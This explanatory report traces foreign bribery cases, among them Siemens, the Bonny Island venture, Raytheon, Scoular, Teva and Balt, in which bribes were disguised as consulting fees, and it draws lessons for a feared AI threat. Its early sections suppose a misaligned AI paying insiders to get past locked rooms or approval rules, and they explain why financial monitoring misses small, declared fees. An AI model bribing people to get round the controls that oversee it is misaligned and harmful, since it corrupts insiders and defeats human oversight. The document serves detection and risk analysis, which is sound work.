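# Bribes Disguised as Consulting Fees: What Foreign Bribery Cases Show About How an AI Could Pay Insiders

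## What a disguised bribe is, and why the question arises for AI

In December 2025 a US court sentenced Glenn Oztemel, a former oil trader from Connecticut, to 15 months in prison for paying over $1 million in bribes to officials at Petrobras, Brazil's state-owned oil company. The two trading firms he had worked for paid the money to an agent as consulting fees and commissions, and the agent passed part of it to the officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Connecticut-Based Oil Trader Sentenced to 15 Months in Prison*.

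A bribe is money or anything else of value given to a person in a position of trust to change how they use that position. A disguised bribe is presented as a lawful payment, such as a consulting fee. Companies that bribed foreign officials have often disguised the payments this way, and their prosecutions have left a public record of contracts, invoices and bank transfers. That record is also relevant to a newer worry that an AI system in control of a real business could bribe people in sensitive posts and call the payments fees.

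### The parts of the payment

In the Petrobras case, Arcadia Fuels and Freepoint Commodities, acting through Oztemel, bribed Petrobras officials, including Rodrigo Berkowitz, a trader based in Houston. They used an intermediary, Eduardo Innecco. An intermediary is a person or company that stands between the payer of a bribe and its recipient, and agents, brokers, consultants and distributors have all filled the role. On paper the payments were for consulting, but they bought inside information, including competitors' bids and confidential prices, which helped the two firms win fuel oil contracts.

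The paperwork looked ordinary. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its indictment that Innecco sent invoices, which employees in Connecticut paid from US bank accounts to and through accounts in Switzerland and Uruguay. But evidence at trial showed that in private messages the men called bribes "breakfast" and "freight deviation" and wrote under invented names. A jury convicted Oztemel in September 2024. Freepoint had by then admitted the bribery and agreed to pay more than $98 million. Innecco fled to Brazil and died in October 2025 without standing trial, and the court dismissed the charges against him, the law firm Willkie (2026) reported.

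A sham consulting agreement is a contract for advice that nobody wants or nobody delivers. Not every disguised bribe involves one, since an agent can do some honest work and pay a bribe out of the same fee.

The payee is often a company, which may be a shell or a front. A shell company exists in law, and often has a bank account, but has no real operations. Shells have plenty of lawful uses, such as holding a property or preparing a merger. A front company does real trade that also gives cover to something else. An examiner who finds that a consultancy has no staff, office or other clients has good reason to doubt that it did any consulting. A front company has staff and clients, so the examiner has to check whether the particular payment matches any work, which is harder.

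The other distinction is between a company's legal owner and its beneficial owner. The legal owner is whoever appears on the register, which may be a lawyer, a relative or another company. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. If a lawyer holds shares in a consultancy on behalf of a minister's brother, the lawyer is the legal owner and the brother is the beneficial owner. Only the brother's ownership would alarm a bank. The definition of a beneficial owner is based on the assumption that a human is in control. If an AI system ran a company day to day, a search for the beneficial owner would still produce a name, but the person named might not have made the decisions.

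### What the FCPA forbids

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977, after several hundred US companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments abroad. The fullest plain account of the law is *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (second edition, 2020), by the U.S. Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The guide explains how the two agencies interpret the law, but it is not legally binding.

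The anti-bribery rules apply to three groups:

- "issuers", meaning companies whose securities trade on a US exchange or that must file reports with the SEC, wherever they have their headquarters;
- "domestic concerns", meaning US citizens, nationals and residents, and businesses that are organised or mainly based in the United States;
- other foreign people and companies that do something to further a corrupt payment while on US territory.

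Officers, employees and agents who act for an issuer or a domestic concern fall under the rules too.

None of these may corruptly offer, promise, authorise or pay anything of value to a foreign official in order to obtain or retain business. "Corruptly" means intending that the official misuse their position. "Foreign official" includes employees of state-controlled companies, which is why a Petrobras trader counted. There is no minimum amount, and the bribe need not reach the official. In one case, a New York property broker gave a middleman $500,000 as the first part of a $2.5 million bribe for an official at a sovereign wealth fund. The broker was guilty even though the middleman didn't know the official and kept the money.

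The business purpose requirement limits which bribes the law covers, though courts read it broadly. Bribes for lower customs duties or a favourable tax ruling can qualify, because they help the payer compete. A narrow exception covers small payments that speed up routine acts. It may cover paying a clerk to get a factory's power switched on, but it does not cover paying an inspector to overlook a missing permit.

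The words "directly or indirectly" in the FCPA are central to disguised bribes. The act bars a payment to any person if the payer knows that some of the money will be passed on to a foreign official. Congress expected payers to use agents to avoid knowing, so it defined knowledge broadly. A payer who is aware of a high probability that the agent will pass money to an official "knows" it, unless he actually believes otherwise.

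*United States v. Kozeny* shows how prosecutors can prove that someone deliberately avoided learning about bribes. A businessman had joined a scheme to bribe officials in Azerbaijan so that the government would privatise the state oil company. He knew that corruption there was pervasive and that his partner had a bad reputation. He had set up two US companies to shield himself and other investors from liability, and on a conference call he had voiced concern that the partner might be paying bribes. In 2011 an appeals court held that these facts justified the trial judge's decision to let the jury consider whether he had deliberately avoided knowing about the bribery.

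Lawyers disagree about how broadly the third-party rule applies. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the statute covers money that reaches an official, but not payments to someone who merely has influence over one. It also criticizes the government for pressing the wider reading in settled cases, where judges have little chance to rule on it.

The FCPA's accounting rules cover much of what its bribery rules miss. An issuer must record its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and must maintain internal controls, such as approvals and reconciliations, that give reasonable assurance that managers authorised each payment. A bribe recorded as a consulting fee is a false entry whatever its size, and the company can be liable for it even if prosecutors cannot prove every element of bribery. These duties extend to the books of subsidiaries that the issuer controls. They do not apply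 to private companies, which leaves a considerable gap if the concern is a small private firm run by an AI system.

Corporate cases have become rare since early 2025, according to the lawyer Thad McBride in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, but the FCPA remains in force.

### When the recipient is someone else

The FCPA punishes only the paying side. Congress filled part of that gap in December 2023 with the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which makes it a crime for a foreign official to demand or take a bribe from a US company or US person, or from anyone while in the United States. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) describes the first case, which became public in November 2026. Prosecutors allege that Ada Serrano, a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta, took cash from a Tennessee company that booked consulate appointments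 for its clients. The company charged each client a single price of about $300, which covered both its genuine services and the bribe. The charges remain unproven, and prosecutors have not publicly charged the company.

If the insider (a person whose job gives access or authority that an outsider wants to use) is a US federal official, the domestic bribery statute, section 201 of the federal criminal code, applies instead of the FCPA. It covers both the giver and the taker, and it has no business purpose test, so a payment meant to induce any breach of official duty is enough. If the favour is classified information, the espionage laws also apply.

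The law is less clear-cut when the person bribed is a private employee, such as a data centre technician. No general federal statute bans bribery between private parties, but prosecutors can use the Travel Act, which makes it a federal crime to use the mail or interstate communications to carry on certain unlawful activities, including bribery that violates a state's commercial bribery law. In 2009 a California company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate both the Travel Act and the FCPA after it bribed employees of private customers as well as foreign officials. Wire fraud and money laundering charges are also possible. The conduct is therefore usually criminal, but the charge depends on the state and the facts, and fewer people are looking for it.

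### Why an AI system might want to pay someone

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and owners did not intend, might need something done that it cannot do itself. The obstacle may be physical, such as a locked server room, or it may be a lack of authority, as when a bank, laboratory or ministry will act only on a particular employee's approval. The AI could try to break in, or to deceive or persuade the employee. If it has money, it could also try to pay someone who can do what it needs.

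Most of what an AI system might pay people to do would be ordinary hiring, such as moving boxes for a fee. A bribe pays someone to breach a duty, for example by skipping a check, copying a file or approving something the rules forbid. The insider's employer would object if it knew, so the payment is disguised as a fee for legitimate work. A business gives the payer both money and a believable reason to send it, and AI agents have already begun to run small businesses in trials. The insider may know from the start what the fee is for, or may believe it is for honest consulting until the unusual request arrives.

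A fair objection is that a capable AI system may have safer options than bribery, since every bribe creates a witness. The appeal of bribery depends a good deal on how likely someone is to notice the money.

### Watching the money, and why it is hard

Employers and governments watch the finances of people in sensitive posts because heavy debt can give a person a motive to sell access, and wealth that a salary doesn't explain can be a sign that the person has already sold it. They watch insiders with government security clearances most closely. The US used to reinvestigate these workers every five or ten years. Continuous vetting replaces those periodic reviews with ongoing, automated checks of criminal, credit and other records, including reports of suspicious financial activity, and a person reviews the results. Workers with the highest clearances must also report an unusual gain of $10,000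 or more. Private employers have much weaker tools. They can require staff to declare outside work, but they don't normally see anyone's bank account.

These methods detect some problems better than others. Credit records show missed payments but reveal little about extra income. A steady consulting fee that is declared and taxed looks like the income of many honest people with a second job. Advice also has no obvious market price, and even a thin report can pass as the work that was paid for. Individual payments can be small, too. In the Atlanta case, the alleged deposits ranged from $100 to $6,000 each, though prosecutors put the total above $375,000, according to CBS News' *Ex-Honduran consul general, sons indicted on bribery and money laundering scheme*.

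Compliance officers therefore look for red flags, which are features of a payment or payee that call for a closer look. The U.S. Department of Justice lists several in its guide: commissions that are too large, services that the contract describes only vaguely, a consultant who usually works in a different line of business, and a payee that is only an offshore shell company. None of these proves bribery alone, and honest contracts are often vague too.

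In a hypothetical group of 10,000 workers with side income, 10 are taking bribes. A check that catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest workers will flag about 509 people, fewer than one in fifty of whom are taking bribes. The check is still worth having because it cuts the pool from 10,000 to about 500, but someone then has to look into each of those people, and nearly all of them will have an innocent explanation.

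### Two differences to keep in mind

FCPA cases concern companies that paid foreign officials for business favours such as contracts, customs clearance and lower taxes. The companies often paid repeatedly over years, which gave investigators a long trail to follow. An AI system might instead pay a private employee once, for a single favour unrelated to winning business. The FCPA might not cover that payment, and the methods its enforcers use may not reliably detect it.

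The other difference is that every payer in those cases was human. Human payers can go to prison, and they have colleagues who may report them. The legal test of knowledge also requires a person who either knew where the money was going or deliberately avoided finding out. If software had drafted the consulting contract and approved the invoice, and no manager had read either, it is not obvious whose knowledge a prosecutor would have to prove.

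## Court records of bribes routed through agents, brokers and offshore companies

Glenn Oztemel went to trial, but few people or companies accused of foreign bribery do, so most of the evidence about bribes paid through intermediaries comes from documents that prosecutors or regulators wrote to bring or settle a case. An indictment sets out charges that a grand jury has approved. An information sets out charges without a grand jury's approval, usually because the defendant has already agreed to plead guilty or settle. The SEC files civil complaints. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company complies with its terms, and the company usually signs an agreed statement of facts.

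These papers often contain exact dates, amounts and contract terms for money leaving a company. They contain much less about where it ended up.

### One payment, traced as far as it goes

In May 2006 the German engineering group Siemens paid $64,800 in connection with the sale of a $1.5 million MRI scanner to Songyuan City Central Hospital in China. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2008) against the company, the sale's project calculation sheet described the payment as "expenses (commission)". The finance chief of Siemens's medical business in China signed the sheet.

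Siemens sent the money through a US bank account to a Singapore account held by an intermediary affiliated with a group of Hong Kong consultants. The SEC alleged that the intermediary did nothing for its commission except pass on bribes.

In about March 2008, a Chinese court convicted the hospital's deputy director, who also ran its radiology department, of corruption. One charge was that he had taken $60,000 from a Siemens salesperson over the same scanner. He received fourteen years in prison for all the charges together.

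Neither the ledger entry nor the conviction shows how the money got from the Singapore account to the salesperson, and the SEC did not explain who withdrew it, when, or how it reached Songyuan. The SEC did describe a cash delivery for a sale in Vietnam that used the same group of consultants. The former finance chief of the local subsidiary recalled that he and the chief executive collected an envelope containing $183,000 from a businessman at a Singapore hotel. They flew to Hanoi and left the cash at the airport with the head of the local medical business, who was negotiating with the health ministry. The Songyuan money may have travelled in much the same way, but that is a guess.

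The amounts also differ by $4,800, or about 7% of the payment. Siemens's intermediaries often kept a small part of the money they were given to pass on, so the difference may have been a fee, though the SEC did not identify it as one. The SEC also did not explain how the Chinese authorities caught the deputy director.

### Bribery as a routine: Siemens and Odebrecht

The SEC counted at least 4,283 payments that Siemens made to bribe officials between March 2001 and September 2007, worth about $1.4 billion in total. Around 70% of the money went through business consultants and other intermediaries. Most of the rest moved through slush funds or as cash, which employees sometimes carried across borders in suitcases.

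Until 1999, German law did not ban foreign bribery and let companies deduct bribes from their taxes, and Siemens's cost sheets commonly listed them as "useful expenditures". Siemens kept making the payments after the law changed and it listed its shares in New York. Many of its consulting agreements were shams. For a set of metro projects in China, Siemens typically promised a consultant a percentage of the project's value orally and signed a written agreement only after it had won the project. Some of the agreements were backdated, and some of the consultant's work was fake.

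Senior people knew a good deal about the payments. In April 2000, the managing board rejected a proposal from the company's general counsel to list every business consultant and have a committee review them. One board member flew to the United States to negotiate payments with an intermediary.

Siemens managers also failed to act on problems that auditors had found. In late 2003 the company's outside auditor, KPMG, flagged €4.12 million in cash that employees had taken to Nigeria. A company lawyer spent one day on the matter, and the employees admitted to him that it was not an isolated event. The finance chief reviewed the lawyer's report, but the company disciplined nobody. Employees named in the report went on paying bribes until November 2006, when police raided Siemens's offices in Munich and arrested them. An internal auditor who raised concerns about another payment channel in 2004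 lost his normal duties and left the following year.

Italian prosecutors were also investigating about €6 million that managers in Siemens's power generation business had paid to two officials at ENEL, a partly state-owned energy company, with the help of a consultant in Dubai. That inquiry cast suspicion on the same consultant's work in Venezuela, where he had a contract to supply $2.6 million of workshop equipment that another firm actually supplied. A finance chief in the transport business was ordered to end the contract, but his replacement transferred the sham contract to a different consultant in Dubai.

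The SEC's *Siemens Aktiengesellschaft* records that Siemens agreed to pay the US and German authorities about $1.6 billion, then the most any company had paid to resolve corruption charges.

Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction group, had a unit for paying bribes, called the Division of Structured Operations. When the group pleaded guilty in a US court in December 2016, it admitted to paying about $788 million in bribes connected with more than 100 projects in twelve countries. Some of the division's money came from overhead charges to subsidiaries and from inflated payments to subcontractors and service providers, which the ordinary accounts showed as construction costs. The division then moved the money through layers of offshore companies to officials and political parties. The group's top executives knew about the division.

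Odebrecht's bribery division had its own payment software and its own message system, in which people used code names. Brazilian investigators reached it through Operation Car Wash, an inquiry that had begun in 2014 with money dealers and spread to Petrobras's contractors. In early 2016 they arrested a secretary from the division, who explained how it worked. Dozens of Odebrecht executives then signed cooperation agreements. The offshore layers made individual transfers harder to follow from outside, but investigators could use the staff's testimony and the division's records to link each code name to a payment.

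### Two agents for one project: the Bonny Island contracts

Between 1995 and 2004 a joint venture called TSKJ won four contracts, together worth more than $6 billion, to build a gas liquefaction plant on Bonny Island in Nigeria. Its members were Technip of France, Snamprogetti of the Netherlands, the US firm KBR and JGC of Japan. The customer was Nigeria LNG, whose largest shareholder was the state oil company.

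The venture hired two agents. Jeffrey Tesler, a London solicitor with a Gibraltar company called Tri-Star, was to bribe senior officials, and Marubeni, a large Japanese trading company, was to bribe lower-level ones. Officially, both supplied what the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2009) of Tesler calls "vaguely described marketing and advisory services".

A company that the venture's members had set up in Madeira signed the contracts. It promised Tri-Star $60 million for the first phase of the plant, then $32.5 million, $51 million and $23 million for later phases. It owed each fee only if the venture won the work. The Madeira company paid from an account in Amsterdam, through banks in New York, to accounts that Tesler controlled in Switzerland and Monaco. By January 2004 it had paid him about $132 million.

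Prosecutors listed three transfers from Tesler to Swiss accounts controlled by an official or an official's representative: $63,000 in 1996, $2.5 million in 2001 and $2.2 million in 2003. Tesler also sent money to a subcontractor, whose employee took a briefcase with $1 million in $100 bills to a state oil company official at an Abuja hotel. The following year, the employee left a vehicle containing about $500,000 in Nigerian currency at the official's hotel. Both deliveries were for a political party. These payments total roughly $6.3 million, less than 5% of what Tesler received. Prosecutors only had to list enough acts to support the charge, so the figure is not an estimate of the total bribes.

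In November 1994, according to the indictment, Tesler told Wojciech Chodan, a salesman at KBR's British affiliate, how the first $60 million would be divided. One top official would get $40–45 million, and others would get the remaining $15–20 million. That split left nothing for Tesler, which is hard to believe. When he pleaded guilty in 2011, he agreed to forfeit almost $149 million but admitted only that he had used the fees "in part" for bribes, according to the Department of Justice's *UK Solicitor Pleads Guilty for Role in Bribing Nigerian Government Officials*. Nobody has published a full account of how much the officials received and how much he kept.

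Even less is public about Marubeni's share. The Department of Justice's *Marubeni Corporation Resolves Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Investigation* states that Marubeni received $51 million, which the venture intended partly for bribes. The charging papers against Tesler and KBR do not trace any payment from Marubeni to a named official.

Senior executives of all four companies sat on the committee that chose the agents and set their fees. They held what they called "cultural meetings", where they discussed using agents to pay bribes. Albert "Jack" Stanley, who ran KBR, met three successive holders of a top government office in Nigeria to arrange for someone to negotiate the bribes.

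An unrelated French investigation of the oil company Elf exposed the scheme. Investigators questioned Georges Krammer, a former senior Technip executive, about €3 million in commissions, and he replied that such commissions were company policy. Technip disputed this and left him to face the charges alone. Sahara Reporters (2009), a Nigerian news site, reports that Krammer, who had worked there for 35 years, was angry and then told a magistrate how Technip paid commissions in Indonesia, Thailand and Nigeria.

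The French inquiry found about $180 million in payments. The Los Angeles Times' *Halliburton Role in Probe Criticized*, written during the investigation, reported that the whole sum went to Tesler's company. Tesler described it as a fee for services or promotion. US prosecutors later said nearly the same total was split between Tesler and Marubeni.

### False studies and false fees: RTX and Scoular

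In October 2024 Raytheon, now part of the US defence group RTX, admitted to bribing a senior officer in the Qatari air force between 2012 and 2016 to win air defence contracts. It did not need an offshore network, because it added subcontracts for studies of air defence operations to its projects and used the payments for those studies to fund the bribes. The SEC put the bribes at nearly $2 million. It also found that Raytheon had paid more than $30 million over about two decades to an agent related to Qatar's ruler. The agent had no background in defence contracting, and there was little evidence that he had done any work.

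Some Raytheon employees knew what the subcontracts were for. The company did not report the scheme, so prosecutors gave it no credit for voluntary disclosure. The SEC had begun demanding records by 2019. Once investigators ask for records, payments disguised as fees for studies are awkward to defend, because someone has to produce the studies and explain who wrote them.

The most recent case involves much smaller sums. Scoular, a grain company in Omaha, Nebraska, shipped corn and other products by train to Mexico, where officials inspected the loads for soil and other impurities. According to the Department of Justice's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, Scoular had its customs brokers bribe inspectors who found impurities between 2013 and 2019 to let the trains through. The brokers paid about $2,000 a train and billed Scoular for "reinspection fees".

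Scoular authorised more than $400,000 in bribes, which suggests they covered around 200 trains, and avoided more than $6.5 million in fees and other costs. Miller & Chevalier's *Crossing Borders*, a law firm's analysis, puts the bribes at almost $6,000 a month. Payments that small would have been easy to overlook in the accounts of a company that ships whole trainloads of grain.

The employees who directed the brokers discussed the shipments and bribes on WhatsApp. The law firm Davis Polk noted that prosecutors did not allege that senior managers took part. One of the brokers, Carlos Leopoldo Alvelais, pleaded guilty in October 2025, nine months before Scoular settled. The Justice Department did not disclose what started the investigation, but it said Scoular had not come forward voluntarily.

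### What the intermediaries added

An intermediary could help distance a company from US law. KBR held its share of the Madeira company through its British affiliate and kept US citizens off the board. According to the Department of Justice's *Information* (2009) against KBR, the company did this deliberately to shield itself from the FCPA. Tesler and Chodan also discussed avoiding US-owned banks, but the fees were in dollars and passed through New York. Eight of those transfers, worth about $19.6 million, were the basis for eight of the eleven counts against the two men. Prosecutors also cited the board arrangement in the charges against KBR as evidence that the company understood the risk.

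Siemens tried something similar for two of its US subsidiaries by having its German headquarters approve and pay their consultants in China. Managers in the US still had to confirm how much each consultant was owed, so they knew about the payments too.

Intermediaries also had contacts that the companies lacked. In Venezuela, Siemens hired a political "fixer" who had advised former presidents, and paid more than $6.8 million to four US companies he controlled. The SEC found payments from those companies' accounts to a former defence minister and other well-connected people. Investigators could use the fixer's contacts as a list of people to look for in his bank records.

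Finally, the intermediaries provided invoices, some more believable than others. Marubeni was a global trading company with plenty of real business. Scoular's brokers cleared its trains through customs, so they had an ordinary reason to bill it. Other payees were unlikely choices for the work. The table lists the service named in several projects and the evidence against it. All but the last example come from the SEC's complaint against Siemens.

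| Project | Service named | Amount | Share of contract | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants, Israel | Market intelligence, help with negotiations | about $20 million | 2.5% | The consultant was a Hong Kong clothing company with no expertise in power generation |
| Mobile network, Bangladesh | Services for the network | about $5.3 million | 13% | Local Siemens managers' statements and internal emails |
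| Telecoms, Nigeria | Supply, installation and commissioning | at least $4.5 million | 3.5% | The consultant did no work, and its representative was a former vice president's wife |
| Medical devices, Vietnam | "Room preparation" | $383,000 | about 6% | Senior managers admitted the purpose |
| Traffic control, Moscow | A traffic study and other services | about $741,000 | 2.7% | A Siemens consultant also worked for the public body that ran the tender |
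| Bonny Island, Nigeria | Marketing and advice | about $183 million | about 3% | A former executive of one of the partners talked to a magistrate |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the Bonny Island figure covers everything the two agents received, including money that wasn't used for bribes, while the other rows are the SEC's figures for bribes or for payments meant to fund them. Most of the percentages are below 10%, as are many honest sales commissions, so a check that looked only for unusually high percentages would have missed several of these payments. It would have been more useful to check whether the agents had relevant expertise, such as whether a clothing company knew anything about turbines.

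The clothing company also shows why a payee's ownership matters, because the brother-in-law of the head of Siemens's Israeli subsidiary owned and managed it. Bank records can sometimes identify an owner whom a contract doesn't name. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found in leaked HSBC files that the bank had recorded a Nigerian politician as the beneficial owner of an account linked to a Gibraltar company. Mail for his account went to Tesler's law firm, and the bank had marked the account as subject to the criminal investigations into Tesler. This gave investigators a person to ask about, though it does not prove the money was a bribe.

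### What they cost

The payers lost control of the money once an intermediary had it, and a channel that hides bribes from auditors can also hide theft from the company. Some of Scoular's bribes benefited people connected with a drug cartel, without the company or its employees knowing. That link helped turn a scheme of modest size into a federal priority. In the Bonny Island case, investigators looked into whether Tesler had also paid kickbacks to executives of the companies that hired him. Siemens made about 1,185 further payments, worth $391 million, without proper controls. The SEC concluded that the money went at least partly to illicit purposes, such as embezzlement and bribes to private companies' employees.

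The payers also could not enforce what they had bought. Siemens paid $140,000 in bribes towards a mobile network contract in Vietnam and lost the tender. In Argentina, it spent years bribing officials over a $1 billion contract for national identity cards, but the government cancelled the contract in 2001. People then demanded the rest of the promised bribes and threatened Siemens's employees. The company paid more than $23 million between 2002 and 2004 to settle those demands. To hide some of it from the internal auditors, managers ran $9.5 million through the books of an unrelated project in China, which left false entries in that project's accounts too.

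US authorities and their partners obtained more than $1.7 billion in penalties in the Bonny Island case, over nine times what the venture had paid its agents. Scoular will pay a criminal penalty of almost $9.8 million, about one and a half times the costs it avoided, plus $414,351 in forfeiture. These comparisons cover only companies that were caught, so they don't show whether bribery was profitable on average.

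### Weak points that recur

The most common problem was a lack of evidence that the consultants had done any work. A sham consulting agreement can name any service, but a real service usually leaves traces, such as a report that somebody used or a record of visits. Siemens's consultants often left none, and where the company had phony work product, it became evidence of the sham. Managers could have discovered this by asking the people who supposedly received the advice. Siemens required two people to sign major documents, but many signers didn't read them. One man approved payments for the Russian subsidiary even though he couldn't read the language of the supporting papers.

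Fees that depended on winning the business were also common, and both Tri-Star's contracts and the Chinese metro deals used them. Such success fees are lawful in many trades, but they give an agent a reason to bribe someone. Siemens banned them for its consultants in June 2005. The Scoular bribes instead had a roughly fixed price per train. If Mexico kept an official record of second inspections, an auditor could have checked each fee against it.

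People involved in these schemes also left written records. The Bonny Island papers include a fax from August 1994 about a message telling Nigeria's "top man" that the venture was ready to do business "in a customary manner". Investigators read several emails from Siemens's managers in Bangladesh that ended with the words "kindly delete this mail once the purpose is done". The SEC also learned that Siemens staff sometimes approved cash withdrawals on sticky notes so that they could remove the signatures later. Such records probably exist partly because a scheme involving several firms and many years cannot run without messages, and some recipient usually keeps them.

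Using the same intermediary for more than one bribery scheme saved effort, but anyone investigating one scheme could then trace the others through that intermediary. Siemens's medical business in Vietnam asked colleagues in the transport business for the name of the consultant who handled their bribes there, and the same Hong Kong group ended up serving both.

Finally, anyone who handled a payment might later refuse to continue or have more reason to talk than to stay quiet. Krammer talked after his employer abandoned him, and the Odebrecht secretary talked after her arrest. Tesler, Chodan, Stanley and Alvelais all pleaded guilty. At Siemens's medical business, a senior manager approved 26 payments to Chinese consultants, then stopped because he feared what would happen to his family if he went to prison. He still refused when the division's finance chief pressed him to carry on. Companies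 could sometimes buy loyalty, as when Siemens gave one manager involved in the Italian bribes €1.8 million in severance.

### What an agreed statement of facts can prove

A signed statement of facts is strong evidence that the basic events took place, because a company rarely admits to a crime it could easily disprove, and both sides have the contracts and bank records. The statement is weaker evidence for anything the two sides did not need to agree on, since they negotiate the text and prosecutors need only enough facts to support the charges. The officials who allegedly took the money have no part in the negotiation, and US court documents usually don't name them.

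A company may also accept a disputed account of the facts because a trial would harm it more than a settlement. An indictment can seriously damage a firm that depends on government contracts or bank loans, even before a verdict. The company's admission therefore does not establish that its employees are guilty, and they may still contest the same facts.

The charges a company faces can depend on how it behaves after the alleged bribery. The SEC accused Siemens of bribery in a civil complaint, which the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Justice Department did not bring a bribery charge. When reporters asked why, a senior official cited Siemens's full cooperation, its reforms and the monitor it had hired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Siemens to pay fines in criminal probe*. A count of criminal bribery charges alone would therefore omit one of the largest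 bribery cases on record.

Court records can contain small errors that nobody has a reason to fix. In its case against KBR, the Department of Justice dated the Madeira company's first payment to Tesler, $1,542,000, to about 15 December 1995. In its indictment of Tesler, filed eleven days later, it dated a payment of the same amount on the same first invoice to about 27 December. The charge does not depend on the exact day. But nobody cross-examined a witness about the date, or about facts that matter more, such as how much of a fee reached an official.

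Even when a company has admitted bribery, prosecutors must still prove the case against an individual, and they can lose. On the day the US Justice Department announced its settlement with Marubeni, it lost a trial over bribes for a Mexican electricity contract, according to Orrick's *DOJ Obtains Settlement of FCPA Charges Against Japanese Trading Company* (2012), a law firm's note. The defendant was a former manager at a unit of the engineering group ABB. ABB's US subsidiary had already pleaded guilty over bribes in Mexico, and a middleman had agreed to testify. The judge acquitted the manager before the defence had to present its case, because the middleman had very little first-hand knowledge. In the Oztemel case, by contrast, a jury convicted the former Freepoint trader after the company had settled.

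Settlement papers are least informative about how a case began. Prosecutors do not have to prove what first alerted them, and they may want to protect a source. The Bonny Island charges describe ten years of meetings and transfers but do not mention that the investigation began after a Technip executive talked, which journalists reported.

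## Court records of bribes received as fees, salaries or family income

Some of the officials in the Siemens and Bonny Island cases received cash or transfers to Swiss accounts, which would be hard to explain to an employer or a tax office. Other officials have received a monthly consulting fee or had a son hired by a bank. Such fees and salaries have an ordinary explanation, and the recipient may even do some work for them. Prosecutors then have to show what the payer wanted from the official, which payment records alone rarely show.

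### Officials and doctors paid as consultants

In August 2001 the Israeli drug maker Teva hired a senior official in Ukraine's health ministry as a "registration consultant". A company cannot sell a drug in Ukraine until the state registers it, and the official held senior posts at the agencies responsible for registration. Teva paid him a monthly fee under a contract it renewed every year. Teva admitted these facts in a 2016 deferred prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

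Teva and its Ukrainian subsidiary gave the official about $200,000 in cash and benefits between June 2002 and March 2011, or roughly $23,000 a year, a small sum for a drug company. One invoice was for a "consultancy fee" of $16,500 for ten months. That is $1,650 a month, which a company could easily pay for honest advice on drug regulation.

The bonuses were more revealing because they were tied to product registrations. In 2003 the official asked for $15,000 for the registration of insulin products. A year later he asked for another $20,000, described as the last payment after the registration certificate had arrived. In 2006 a Teva employee labelled a $10,000 payment a "Bonus for Copaxone registration", referring to the company's multiple sclerosis drug. When Teva applied to register a product in January 2008, it addressed the application to the official himself.

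He may well have helped get Teva's drugs registered, as the contract described. But the state already employed him to deal with registrations, and Teva was paying him to use that position in its favour. A 2006 travel request called him "a great help to us" and proposed repaying him with an annual trip to Israel. Neither Teva nor the prosecutors recorded whether he had told the ministry about the fee or paid tax on it.

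According to *DOJ and SEC Close Out 2016 with a $520 Million FCPA Settlement*, a note by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, Teva claimed that it learned of bribery concerns only in 2012, from the US government and its own employees. That claim is doubtful, because a senior Teva executive had signed an extension of the Ukrainian contract in 2003. Still, prosecutors learned about the Ukrainian payments from Teva. In a related plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice credited the company with disclosing conduct in Ukraine and Russia that the department had not known about.

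A more recent case involves Balt, a French maker of medical devices, and a senior doctor at the state-owned university hospital in Reims. In March 2026 US prosecutors declined to charge Balt, which had reported itself and agreed to give up about $1.2 million in profit, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation with Balt SAS* (2026). Two weeks earlier a grand jury had indicted David Ferrera, a former executive of Balt's US subsidiary, and Marc Tilman, a Belgian sales consultant. Both men are presumed innocent, and the claims about them below are allegations.

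Balt sold coils that doctors use to treat brain aneurysms. According to the indictment in *United States of America v. David Ferrera and Marc Tilman* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026), Tilman calculated what he owed the doctor by counting coils. In November 2017 he wrote that 68 coils at €200 each came to €13,600. He suggested billing Balt's subsidiary for a two-day session for distributors in eastern Europe, and Ferrera replied that this was acceptable. In 2018 Tilman proposed a bonus for himself that he would pass on to the doctor, to avoid more fake training courses. He later called the bonus "a CAMOUFLAGE" in an email.

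The alleged transfers fit those messages. In January 2019 the subsidiary sent Tilman's company about €25,000, and four days later Tilman's company sent about €25,000 to the doctor's personal account. Ferrera and Tilman also had a personal financial motive, because they had been owners of Blockade Medical, the US company that Balt bought in 2016, and each stood to gain millions of dollars if its products sold well enough after the purchase.

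The doctor received about €539,000 from 2017 onwards under fake consulting contracts with Tilman's company, according to *US–French coordination in anti-corruption enforcement* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the two settlements. Nobody reported the money to the hospital or to Transparence Santé, the French website that is supposed to list health companies' payments to medical staff.

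The bribes were also large for the business involved. Willkie's *DOJ declines to prosecute medical device company Balt for FCPA violations* (2026) reports that US prosecutors put the bribes at about $602,000, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Bribery Declination Offers Blueprint for Global Medtech M&A* (2026) puts the revenue from the scheme at about $1.68 million. If both figures cover the same sales, more than a third of the revenue went to the doctor. By comparison, most of the Siemens payments in the table above were less than 10% of the contract.

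Balt discovered the payments during an internal inquiry into allegations about a former Blockade manager and disclosed them on 22 May 2023, according to the Parquet National Financier's *Communiqué de presse du procureur de la République financier* (2026). The Parquet National Financier is the French prosecution office for serious financial crime. One of its prosecutors later said that her office had asked Balt to stop its own inquiry, and that the element of surprise had let investigators access data that someone might otherwise have erased. The last transfer in the indictment was on 7 September 2023, more than three months after Balt's disclosure and the same day that French prosecutors handed the case to the gendarmes in Reims.

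DLA Piper also describes payments of about €54,800 to the company of a second doctor, who worked at a private hospital in Belgium. The French settlement covers those payments because French law also bans private-sector bribery. The US decision covers only the Reims doctor, whose job at a state hospital made him a foreign official under the FCPA.

### A consultant whom the contract did not name

In 2001 Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, was trying to win oil and gas work in Iran. Its staff met a former president's son who headed a subsidiary of Iran's state oil company. They tested his influence by asking him to send them a message through the oil minister, and concluded that he was powerful.

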